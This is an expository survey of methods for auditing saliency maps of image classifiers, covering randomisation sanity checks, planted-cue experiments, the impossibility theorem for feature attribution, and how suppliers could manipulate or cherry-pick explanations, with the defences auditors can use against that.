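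Researchers designed tasks on which a trained and a random network should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damage. The guided backpropagation map of an intact digit now differed clearly between the trained and the random network. In another, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. The guided backpropagation map of a network trained to an accuracy of about 0.77 highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map covered both photographs.

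This contradicts the broad claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model, but not the narrower finding by Sixt and colleagues that the map ignores the last layers. Yona and Greenfeld compared a trained network with a completely random one, so the early layers also differed, and guided backpropagation does depend on those. Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that a failure is specific to a combination of method, network and task. Like the digits, the lungs in chest X-rays are nearly always in the same place, so a result from everyday photographs may not apply to X-rays. An auditor should run the test on the model under review, with the kind of images that model processes.

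Yona and Greenfeld also worry that the test is too easy. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed their version, so it gave no reason to choose between them.

### Noise and the order of randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by their test scores. Part of the trouble is structural similarity itself, which includes the factor

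(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the scores vary within a patch of each map, σ_AB measures how far they vary together, and C is a small constant. For two unrelated noise patterns σ_AB is about zero, and so is the result. A program that coloured pixels at random, with new colours each time, would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, so a low similarity may come from the noisiness of the map and not from its sensitivity to the model.

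The order of randomisation also matters, because starting at the output leaves the early layers intact for most of the cascade. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the later layers can't make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Neurons that respond strongly also tend to stay important when the later layers are randomised. Suppose one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. By the formula of Binder and colleagues, when the more active group adds to the output, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of adding more under random weights.

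Some networks hardly change when one layer is randomised. ResNet-34, for example, has skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one of its late layers, the class scores still correlated strongly with the originals, so it was correct that the LRP map barely changed.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with occlusion. In each of 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with a blurred copy and measured the drop in the model's output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP picked regions that mattered more than those picked by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. They acknowledge that blurring produces unnatural images. Most of the photographs also show one main object, so a method can do well by finding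 that object even if it doesn't show why the model chose the class. Their advice to use the randomisation test to decide whether randomisation affects a map, but not to rank the methods that pass, still seems sound.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and checks whether the map becomes more complex, rather than comparing maps directly. The reasoning is that trained weights should produce a more orderly map than random ones. Efficient MPRT could be harder to apply to a cue such as scanner contrast, where even a faithful map of the trained model would spread over the whole image.

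Whether a map passes this check can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a network for medical images that produces its own map. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but two other measures suggested that the map had changed. The rank correlation between patches was negative, and the most highlighted tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor choice for smooth maps without negative scores. For example, the maps (1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2) rank four patches in exactly opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.98.

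### Vision transformers and a study of sick cattle

Most early work used convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, through a series of blocks, lets every patch draw on information from all the others. Valerio and Ticona (2026), in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, tested maps for both kinds of model. They took three convolutional networks and three vision transformers that others had already trained, and added a small classifier, the head, to label cattle in photographs as healthy or as having one of the two diseases.

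They used Grad-CAM for the convolutional networks and a similar product of gradients and activations for the transformers. To set a ceiling for the correlations, they trained 25 heads per network and compared the maps from one half of the heads with those from the other, which gave correlations of 0.950 to 0.983. As a floor, they used the correlation with the map of a different image of the same class.

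With a random head, correlations with the original maps fell to between 0.025 and 0.191 over 24 images. With only the last block of the network random, they lay between −0.070 and 0.105 over 12 images. All six networks' maps passed. But another method for the transformers, LeGrad, hardly reacted to the last block:

| Vision transformer | Correlation, last block random | Predictions changed | Correlation, all blocks random |
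|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 0.958 | 8 of 12 | 0.003 |
| CLIP | 0.938 | 4 of 12 | −0.060 |
| MAE | 0.957 | 6 of 12 | 0.122 |

The model's predictions changed, which considerably weakens one possible defence of LeGrad. Binder and colleagues defended the LRP map by arguing that skip connections may have left the model almost unchanged, and vision transformers also have skip connections. Twelve images is a small sample, but the difference between 0.94 and 0.1 is too large to blame on it. Valerio and Ticona left LeGrad out of the maps they presented, but an auditor who had run only the full cascade would have passed it.

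*Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that the cascade destroyed its maps of the transformer DeiT-small. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, built a transformer-like network that produces its own maps, and found correlations below 0.5 after randomisation. They count this as a pass, but 0.5 is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the correlation between the maps of two different dogs. If that is also 0.5, because dogs tend to be in the middle of the picture, nothing specific to the image has survived randomisation, whereas a baseline of 0.1 would mean that a good deal has.

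*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations that produce the maps instead of the maps themselves. Its measure distinguishes trained networks from random ones even when their maps look alike. That is useful to a researcher, but a reviewer sees only the map and still could not tell a trained network from a random one.

The idea has also spread beyond image maps. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which describes what a model's neurons respond to, requires nine checks before anyone reads the results. Two are null tests of whether the arithmetic or the sampling alone could have produced the same profile. If either test fails, the user should not read the results. The other seven only set limits on how the method can be used. Users must repeat the checks for each new model.

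### Why passing is not enough

Rotating all of a method's maps by 180 degrees leaves the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps unchanged. A method that passed the test would therefore still pass, even though its maps now highlight the wrong part of the image. Passing shows that a map depends on the model's weights, which is necessary for a faithful map but not sufficient.

Passing this check also doesn't show whether the model is sound. The toy classifier's plain gradient passes because it changes when the weights change, but the model still relies on a hospital tag.

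The cattle study contains an example of this gap. Valerio and Ticona shrank each photograph to 4 by 4 pixels, too coarse to show a blister or a lump. A simple classifier still recognised 65% of the foot-and-mouth cases, probably because many of those photographs were close-ups of mouths held open by gloved hands. The full networks may or may not have used the same shortcut. Their maps had passed the test, but Valerio and Ticona say the maps can neither confirm nor contradict that the networks used it, and call a pass "a weak guarantee". In a study with data from three hospitals, maps also passed this test but still missed the model's errors. To learn whether a map would reveal a particular cue, an examiner has to know that the model relies on that cue, which is why examiners plant cues.

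### What an auditor should record

"The map passed a sanity check" can describe very different experiments. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised ten layers chosen at random and used 32 pictures of pets. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and reported a structural similarity of about 0.45 to 0.56, with no agreed value that would count as failure. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution to choices that papers leave unstated, and the same could easily happen with the test. A usable record would contain:

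- the mapping method, with its baseline, its treatment of signs and the version of the code;
- which layers the tester randomised, in what order, and how many times with fresh random weights;
- the number of images, and how many predictions changed at each step;
- the measure of similarity, preferably with a second one of a different kind;
- the threshold for passing, fixed before the test;
- the similarity between maps of different images, as a floor, and between maps from equally good versions of the model, as a ceiling.

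The count of changed predictions helps auditors avoid failing a map that correctly stayed the same. The record should also include the code version because of the bug that Sixt and colleagues found.

The result can depend on the threshold even when correlations are low. After Valerio and Ticona randomised the head, every correlation was below 0.2, but four of the six networks would have failed a rule that the new map be no more similar to the original than a map of another animal. That rule is too strict when only the head is random, since the intact layers below it should preserve some of the map. It makes more sense after a full cascade has randomised every layer, though even then a map may keep traces of the image.

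Auditors should also record what happened when the software returned no usable map. One of the convolutional networks, EfficientNetV2-M, gave an empty map for 8 of the 12 images after the full cascade, and Valerio and Ticona left the network's correlation undefined. An auditor who dropped those images without saying so would be reporting a result from only four images.

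## Checking that a map finds a cue known to be there

Examiners cannot be certain that a model trained on ordinary hospital data relies on a particular cue, so they add a cue to the training images of one class. They then train a model, confirm that it has learned the cue, and check whether the maps highlight it.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared in only one class, which for the hand X-rays was the pre-puberty stage.

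To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they calculated a spurious score. The tester takes images that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the cue's class, adds the cue, and counts how many switch:

spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class / images tested

Suppose a model sees 200 hand X-rays without tags and calls 40 of them pre-puberty. The tester pastes a tag onto the other 160. If the model now calls 144 of those pre-puberty, its score is 144/160 = 0.9. If it changes its answer on only 12, its score is 0.075. Adebayo and colleagues count a model as spurious if it scores above 0.85, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every cue and class, so their results don't cover a model that relies on a tag only some of the time.

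The spurious score doesn't require a map. An auditor who already suspects a tag can paste one onto clean images and see whether the predictions change, so maps would be most useful for cues that nobody suspects.

### What the maps showed

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by structural similarity, reading 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They used three measures:

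- Known cue: how closely a spurious model's map of an image with the cue matches a "true" map that highlights only the cue. A high score is good.
- Cause for concern: how similar the maps of a spurious and a normal model are on images without the cue. A high score is bad, because nothing in the map would alert an auditor.
- False alarm: how similar the maps of the two models are on images with the cue. A high score is bad, because both maps would suggest reliance on the cue. A variant compares the normal model's map with the true map.

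These are the scores for the tag on hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the true map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

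The maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for agreement with the tag when a model used it, and still scored 0.46 to 0.61 when a model ignored it. In the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for models that ignored it (0.76) than for models that used it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it.

A larger experiment on false alarms had a similar result. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs. They made a second training set with the watermark on half of each, and a third with no watermarks. Models trained on the first set did use the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar images to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. Yet five mapping methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of model. The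 presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training explained at most 3%.

Some of that highlighting may have been correct. The AUC of models trained without watermarks dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one, so the watermark affected their output a little. The highlighting is harder to justify for models trained with the watermark on half of each class, which performed almost equally well with and without it.

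The maps missed the blur, although the models were using it. Known-cue scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three sets of images, so even an auditor who expected a blurred background would have seen little sign of it in the maps. However, another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur on hand X-rays, using a differently named measure that appears to make the same comparison. Adebayo and colleagues don't explain the difference. The failure on blur is plausible, since a blur has no sharp outline to highlight, but the exact scores need to be replicated.

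### Does the evidence support the claim about unknown cues?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps are ineffective when the auditor doesn't know the cue, citing the cause-for-concern scores. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three sets of images, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. The maps of spurious and normal models differed even on clean images, whereas the claim requires them to be similar. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, fits the claim well.

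A low score doesn't prove that the maps would alert an auditor either, because an auditor usually has only one model and no normal version to compare it with. Two normal models trained from different random starting weights might also have maps with a similarity of only 0.37, in which case the tag would have nothing to do with the difference. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind but don't report that comparison, so the evidence on whether the maps would alert anyone has to come largely from the study of people.

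The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group knew about possible spurious cues and the other did not. Participants saw one of these:

- SmoothGrad maps;
- TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as "tag";
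- the training images with the most influence on a prediction;
- predictions alone, as a control.

The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk marks results that the paper reports as statistically significant, apparently in comparison with the control.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
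| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A median of 3 is not a rejection, and only the TCAV group that knew about possible cues went below it. But participants who had maps and no warning rated the spurious model lower than the normal one (3 against 4), and lower than the control group rated it, so the maps seem to have made them hesitate. Telling participants about possible cues didn't change the SmoothGrad medians, so the study doesn't show that the maps failed because people didn't know what to look for. It also doesn't make clear whether participants saw images containing the cue, which would make the cue much easier to notice.

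The safest conclusion is that maps don't reliably lead people to reject a bad model, with or without a warning. For images that lack the cue, the toy classifier still provides the better argument, since an absent tag adds nothing to its score.

That argument has exceptions. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a small experiment in which every training image of a car had a white square, 5 pixels wide, in the corner, and no image of a cat did. On test images without the square, the Grad-CAM map still peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time, and the gradient map peaked there 56% of the time. With only two classes, a missing square is evidence for "cat", so the model's output may well depend on the corner even when it is empty. An auditor who saw the same blank corner highlighted in image after image would have good reason to look at the training data.

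### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps may contain information about unknown cues that people can't see. They replaced the human reader with a classifier:

1. Train 100 models with a planted cue and 100 without.
2. Compute maps for 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from a map which kind of model it came from.
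3. Test the classifier on maps from the remaining 30 of each kind. Its accuracy is the divergence score, and 0.5 is guessing.

With Integrated Gradients, accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 on pictures of simple flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on three-dimensional ones. Accuracy on the three-dimensional shapes was still 0.98 or higher when the image had no cue and belonged to an unrelated class, although a person sees nothing suspicious in the maps for those images.

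They also criticised the three earlier measures because heat maps of pure noise scored between 0.965 and 0.996 on all of them. The same noise had a divergence score of 0.51, as it should. The criticism may depend on the settings, because Adebayo and colleagues found almost no structural similarity between random images. The results might differ because the constant in the similarity formula can dominate when a map's values vary little.

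The reply shows that the information exists, at least for simple shapes, but an auditor couldn't easily use it. Someone had to train dozens of models on a particular cue before the classifier could recognise its traces, so the cue was unknown only to the person looking at the map. To help with a cue nobody knows about, a classifier trained on tags would also have to detect stripes or scanner noise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puvol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) describes a more practical method, which uses correlations computed from many maps to locate regions that may be linked to a sensitive attribute.

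### Making sure the model has no alternative

A model may use other features besides the planted cue. A spurious score of 0.9 means the tag is usually enough to change the answer, but the model may still use the bones when there is no tag. The "true" map highlights only the tag, so a map that correctly showed both would score lower when compared with it.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier experiment with dogs and birds on backgrounds that revealed the label. A model trained on those images could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so the background was not the only feature a map could correctly highlight. To fix this, they took photographs of two similar bird species, flipped each label with a probability of one half, and then added a cue to every image with a positive label. The bird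 then carries no information about the label, so a model that scores above 95% has to use the cue.

They measured the share of the map's total score that falls in the region where the cue can appear:

share = Σ |sᵢ| inside the region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

If four patches have scores of 6, 2, −1 and 1 and the cue covers the first, the cue's share of the total absolute score is 6/10. For these models, the share should be close to 1. The region has to include every place where a cue could have been, because a model can also use the cue's absence.

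None of the five methods consistently achieved a share close to 100% on the five cues, which were blur, dimming, a colour shift, pixel noise and a watermark. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region took up 40% of the image, where an evenly coloured map would have scored 40%. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they may be especially misleading about negative predictions. Making a cue more visible consistently raised the share only for SHAP on watermarks. This is awkward for auditors, who need the most help with faint cues.

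### Three cues in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, had better results in chest X-rays. They trained models to detect an enlarged heart and planted one of three cues in the images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction at the bottom. The cue appeared in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images, in both the training and the test data. The AUC rose with the percentage and was almost 1 at 100%, so the models most likely to rely on the cue had the best performance figures.

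Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the cue's pixels that rank in the map's top tenth. If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the top tenth, the score is 0.75. They also compared each image's maps with and without the cue, since a map should change if the prediction does.

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal. Attri-Net generates a map for each disease and then predicts from those maps with a simple regression, so it is not a post-hoc method. SHAP was extremely good at finding tags but did poorly on the bright lines, perhaps because a small tag fits inside one of its patches and a long thin line doesn't. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training data contained the cue.

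Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding reliance on spurious cues. That holds for images with a visible, localised cue, which is an easier problem than finding an unknown cue. Their comparison at 0% may also count some correct highlighting as false alarms. They included only images whose prediction flipped when they added the cue, and they expected a good map not to highlight it in models trained without it. But if adding the cue flips such a model's prediction, the model did respond to the cue, and a map that highlights it is correct.

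### What the impossibility theorem rules out

SHAP's success with tags might suggest that auditors just need to choose the right method. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing at one common task: telling whether a model responds to a small change in a feature. The theorem has four assumptions:

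- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- The method is linear: if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range that the question is about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight lines outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

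The proof constructs two models that behave differently but have the same map:

1. Take models that depend on a single feature t. By completeness, the feature's score is f(t) minus the average of f over the baseline.
2. Choose two behaviours near the image, such as a flat line and a rising one.
3. Outside the small range, tilt the straight lines until both models have the same score. This is always possible, because the score depends on the baseline and the model family allows any slope there.
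4. A rule that looks only at the map must now give the same verdict on both models, so if it is right about one, it is wrong about the other.

Suppose a tag has brightness t, with t = 1 in the image and t = 0 in the black baseline, and let f(t) be a model's output. Model A always outputs 0. Model B outputs 0 at t = 0, −1 at 0.9, 0 at 1 and 1 at 1.1, with straight lines in between. Integrated Gradients gives the tag an attribution of f(1) − f(0) = 0 for both models. But dimming the tag by a tenth lowers B's output by 1 and leaves A's unchanged.

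In general, call the worst-case chance of flagging a model that responds to the feature the sensitivity, and the worst-case chance of clearing one that doesn't the specificity. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has 0.5 for both, so it already reaches this limit.

The theorem concerns small changes, but an auditor usually wants to know what happens if the tag disappears. The range of inputs covered by that question includes the black baseline, so the third assumption fails. For a model that depends only on the tag, f(1) − f(0) is exactly the effect of removing it. Deep networks combine features, so this isn't a general guarantee, but it helps explain how SHAP can find tags in chest X-rays without contradicting the theorem.

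A worst-case theorem also doesn't show how often trained networks behave like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on three standard image collections and found that SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and two gradient methods all performed close to chance. The test was harsh because it was about individual pixels, and a single pixel rarely matters much. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient if the change is small enough, but the plain gradient did no better on these images.

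Their alternative is to query the model repeatedly. The tester picks random values of the feature within a range δ and checks whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If L is the fastest rate at which the output can change, n queries give perfect specificity and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries are enough for a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten pixels at once.

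### A procedure to copy

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of the planned explanation method on models certain to use a known feature, before anyone interprets maps of the real model. The developer would probably have to do this, as with the shuffled-label test. The steps below combine their advice with the controls from the other experiments.

1. Choose the cues to plant. Include a small one, such as a tag, and one that covers much of the image, such as a blur or a change of contrast. Match their size and faintness to what could occur in the real data.
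2. Using the same type of network as the model under review, train several models with the cue in one class, several with the cue spread evenly over all classes, and several without it.
3. Calculate the spurious score of each model. Keep those above 0.85 and below 0.1, and report how many fell in between. For a stricter test, randomise the labels first so that only the cue predicts them.
4. Compute maps with exactly the settings used in the developer's file, for the class that goes with the cue. Do this for the same images with and without the cue.
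5. Record how much of each map falls on the cue's region, and compare it with the region's share of the image. Also record how similar the maps of two normal models are, as a baseline.
6. Show the maps in random order to reviewers who don't know the cue, and ask them what each model relies on. Trials with clinicians need more than this, but even a small blind test is better than the opinion of the person who planted the cue.
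7. Count the detections and the false alarms. Suppose reviewers flag the tag in 80 of 100 maps from models that use it and in 60 of 100 from models that don't. If the auditor thought there was a 20% chance that the real model used the tag, seeing it highlighted should raise that to only 25%, because the odds go from 1 to 4 to 1 to 3.
8. Limit the conclusion to the cues, images and mapping method in the test. If the method missed the planted blur, a clean-looking map of the real model is not evidence that the model ignores blur.

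## Checking whether a map could have been altered on purpose

A company that submits maps to a regulator wants approval, whereas the researchers in the planted-cue experiments wanted to know whether the maps worked. The regulator therefore also has to check whether someone chose or altered the maps to make the model look good. Research since 2019 has shown that a map can change while the prediction stays the same.

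One way to alter a map on purpose is to alter the image. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs and got maps that closely matched patterns they had chosen beforehand. One map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The team tested six mapping methods, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, on 100 images each, and the predicted class never changed.

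The other main way to alter a map is to change the model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that any classifier can be replaced with one that gives the same outputs on realistic data but produces almost any maps its maker wants. In the paper's credit-scoring example, the original model depended mostly on the applicant's gender. An altered version made the same decisions, but its explanations highlighted completely different features.

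*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) showed that the problem extends to vision-language models. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveyed more than 50 papers and described further variants, such as tampering with SHAP's reference data or building a model whose maps change only when a certain pattern appears in the image.

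### Why the same output can have a different map

Let f(x) be a model's output as the brightness x of one pixel goes from 0 to 1, and add a tiny ripple:

g(x) = f(x) + 0.001 × sin(x/0.0001)

g′(x) = f′(x) + 10 × cos(x/0.0001)

A sine stays between −1 and 1, so the two outputs never differ by more than 0.001. But the ripple rises and falls so quickly that the slopes can differ by up to 10. If f has a slope of 4, as it does for the tag in the toy classifier, the slope of g can be anything from −6 to 14. At some points it is 0, and a gradient map would leave the pixel blank there.

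The ripple also shows why a tiny change to the image can matter. Moving x by 0.0003 turns the ripple's slope from 10 to about −10, while its value changes by less than 0.001. The gradient describes changes much smaller than an ordinary image file can record, because the file stores 256 brightness levels about 0.004 apart, and roughly six ripples would fit between one level and the next.

Real networks don't contain this exact ripple, but their gradients can turn sharply too. Dombrowski and colleagues blame curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes direction. For networks without sharp corners, they prove that

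change in map ≤ largest curvature × distance between the images

Here the map is the gradient rescaled to length 1, and the distance is measured along a path of images that all have the same output.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalize the ripple example in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some way the model could behave on other data. Gradients are informative for linear functions, but not once tiny wiggles are added. They become informative again if both their size and how fast they can change are limited. The proofs are for tabular data, and the group leaves the consequences for images to future work.

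Anders and colleagues use a different gap, which doesn't require a ripple. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same brightness in every real image. Then 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ give the same output on every real image, so training can't distinguish them, but their gradients are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). If images with D pixels vary in only d independent ways, an altered model's map can match any suitably rescaled target with a mean squared error of at most d/D. For 50,000 pixels and 500 independent ways, this bound is 0.01.

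### A supplier may only need to choose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a supplier can get a convenient explanation without attacking anything. They distinguish adversarial settings from cooperative ones, such as debugging, where everyone wants the most useful explanation. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, has a reason to give an explanation the applicant can't contest. The law may require the bank to explain its decision, but a complicated model has no single correct explanation. The bank can choose among several defensible methods and settings, and an outsider can't prove that it chose wrongly.

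Because explanation methods disagree, a supplier has many different maps to choose from. Sarpong and Commey report a low rank correlation between methods, which they take from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists interviewed for that study, 84% had met such disagreements in their daily work, and the study found no principled way that they resolved them.

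The reference data can matter as much as the method. Take the toy classifier again (z = 3 × lesion + 4 × tag − 2) and an image with both a lesion and a tag. SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between this image and the average reference image:

| Reference images | Lesion | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Several hospitals: 20% have a lesion, 10% a tag | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| One hospital: 50% have a lesion, all have a tag | 1.5 | 0 |

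Both rows use the same model and image, but the tag is the most important feature in the first row and irrelevant in the second. A supplier could easily defend the second choice, because comparing patients within one hospital sounds like good practice. Bordt and colleagues show the same effect with two population groups.

The supplier also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained two models that agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even for patients who got the same prediction from both. *X Hacking* (2024) gives a name to the practice of picking a model for its explanation. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, measure how much room there is for it:

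hackability = 1 − (near-best models that rank the most agreed-on feature in their top k / all near-best models)

If 20 models perform almost equally well and the feature they most agree on ranks in the top three for 12 of them, the score is 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. On 28 tabular datasets, the scores depended on the software that built the models, and H2O left users considerably more exposed than AutoGluon. The evidence for images is more limited, but *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites work on medical images in which maps reproduced poorly from one network architecture to another.

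Bordt and colleagues, who worked with tabular data, count medical decision support as largely cooperative, because a company that makes a skin cancer detector wants to help the doctors who use it. That seems right for the map a doctor sees. When the same company puts maps in an approval file, its interests differ from the notified body's. But a company that expects to deal with the same body for years has a reason to be honest, and Bordt and colleagues say that trust in explanations depends on such repeated contact.

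### Access, commitments and smoothing

The most obvious remedy is to give the auditor access to the model's weights. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines what an auditor can do with only the model's outputs and explanations for a sample of data. Explanations such as gradients and LIME describe a small region around one input, so the auditor needs other data from that region to check them. If the region covers one image in a million, collecting ten images from it takes a sample of about ten million. The paper concludes that in such cases an auditor needs more access to the model to verify the explanations.

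Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner with full access could rule out tampering with the explanation code. But they argue that access wouldn't show which of several reasonable explanations is correct, and that an examiner who can query the model would do better to ignore the supplier's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. This is good advice about the supplier's maps, but auditors can still make their own. DeGrave and colleagues, who had no incentive to make the COVID-19 models look good, used maps to find out which cues to test in them.

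A supplier can also commit to its method in advance. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which the supplier publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that ties it to particular model weights and LIME settings without revealing the weights. Each explanation then comes with a proof that the supplier computed it from those weights and settings. The burden was modest in tests on small tables of data rather than X-rays: for neural networks with standard LIME, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify. The system prevents a supplier from using one model for predictions and another for explanations. A supplier could still try many combinations of weights and settings in private and commit to the most flattering one, so the method should come from the auditor or a published standard.

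Smoothing deals with the ripple directly. Over a step of size h, the ripple can change the average slope by at most 0.002/h. With h = 0.1 that is 0.02, compared with 10 for the slope at a single point. SmoothGrad's averaging has a similar effect. Dombrowski and colleagues instead compute the map with a rounded version of each ReLU:

softplus(x) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βx))

Replacing ReLU with softplus rounds off the corner in the function, and a smaller value of softplus's parameter β makes the corner rounder and lowers the limit on curvature. This smoothing recovered the original maps of altered images. It needs only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. Someone who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, but both smoothing methods were substantially harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed versions. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural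 Networks* (2020) builds the smoothness into the model during training.

Smoothing is a less convincing defence when the model itself has been altered. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes models trained to have misleading gradients without losing accuracy. Their SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps also became uninterpretable, although the manipulation had targeted only the plain gradient. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) reports that carefully designed attacks could still get past existing defences. Anders and colleagues had more success with a different defence, which keeps only the part of the map that lies along directions in which real data vary. An auditor would need representative images to estimate those directions.

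### Has anyone done this in a real product?

None of the works discussed here documents a manipulated map in a deployed product. The attacks that Baniecki and Biecek tabulate are experiments on research datasets, and 8 of the 11 image studies they count used ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Because these works are research papers rather than incident records, they can't rule out that such manipulation has happened in deployed products. It would also be hard to notice, since the predictions stay the same.

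Favourable selection is probably the more realistic worry for an auditor. It takes no special skill, and a developer can try several methods and keep the map that "makes sense" without meaning to deceive anyone. The German Federal Office for Information Security has published a white paper on explanations in adversarial settings.

### Checks on a submitted map

An auditor should find out who computed the map and what they left out. If the supplier computed it, the supplier should record in the file how many models, methods and settings it tried and how it chose among them. It is safer for the auditor to choose the method, baseline and reference data, and to name the images only after the supplier has finalized the model.

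The auditor should also confirm that the map came from the model in the product. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the supplier swapped the model, the hash of the weights used to make the maps would differ from the hash of the weights in the product. To check for altered images, the auditor can compare their hashes with those of the originals in a hospital's archive, or use images the supplier has never handled. Recomputing even twenty randomly chosen maps would show whether the supplier's maps are reproducible.

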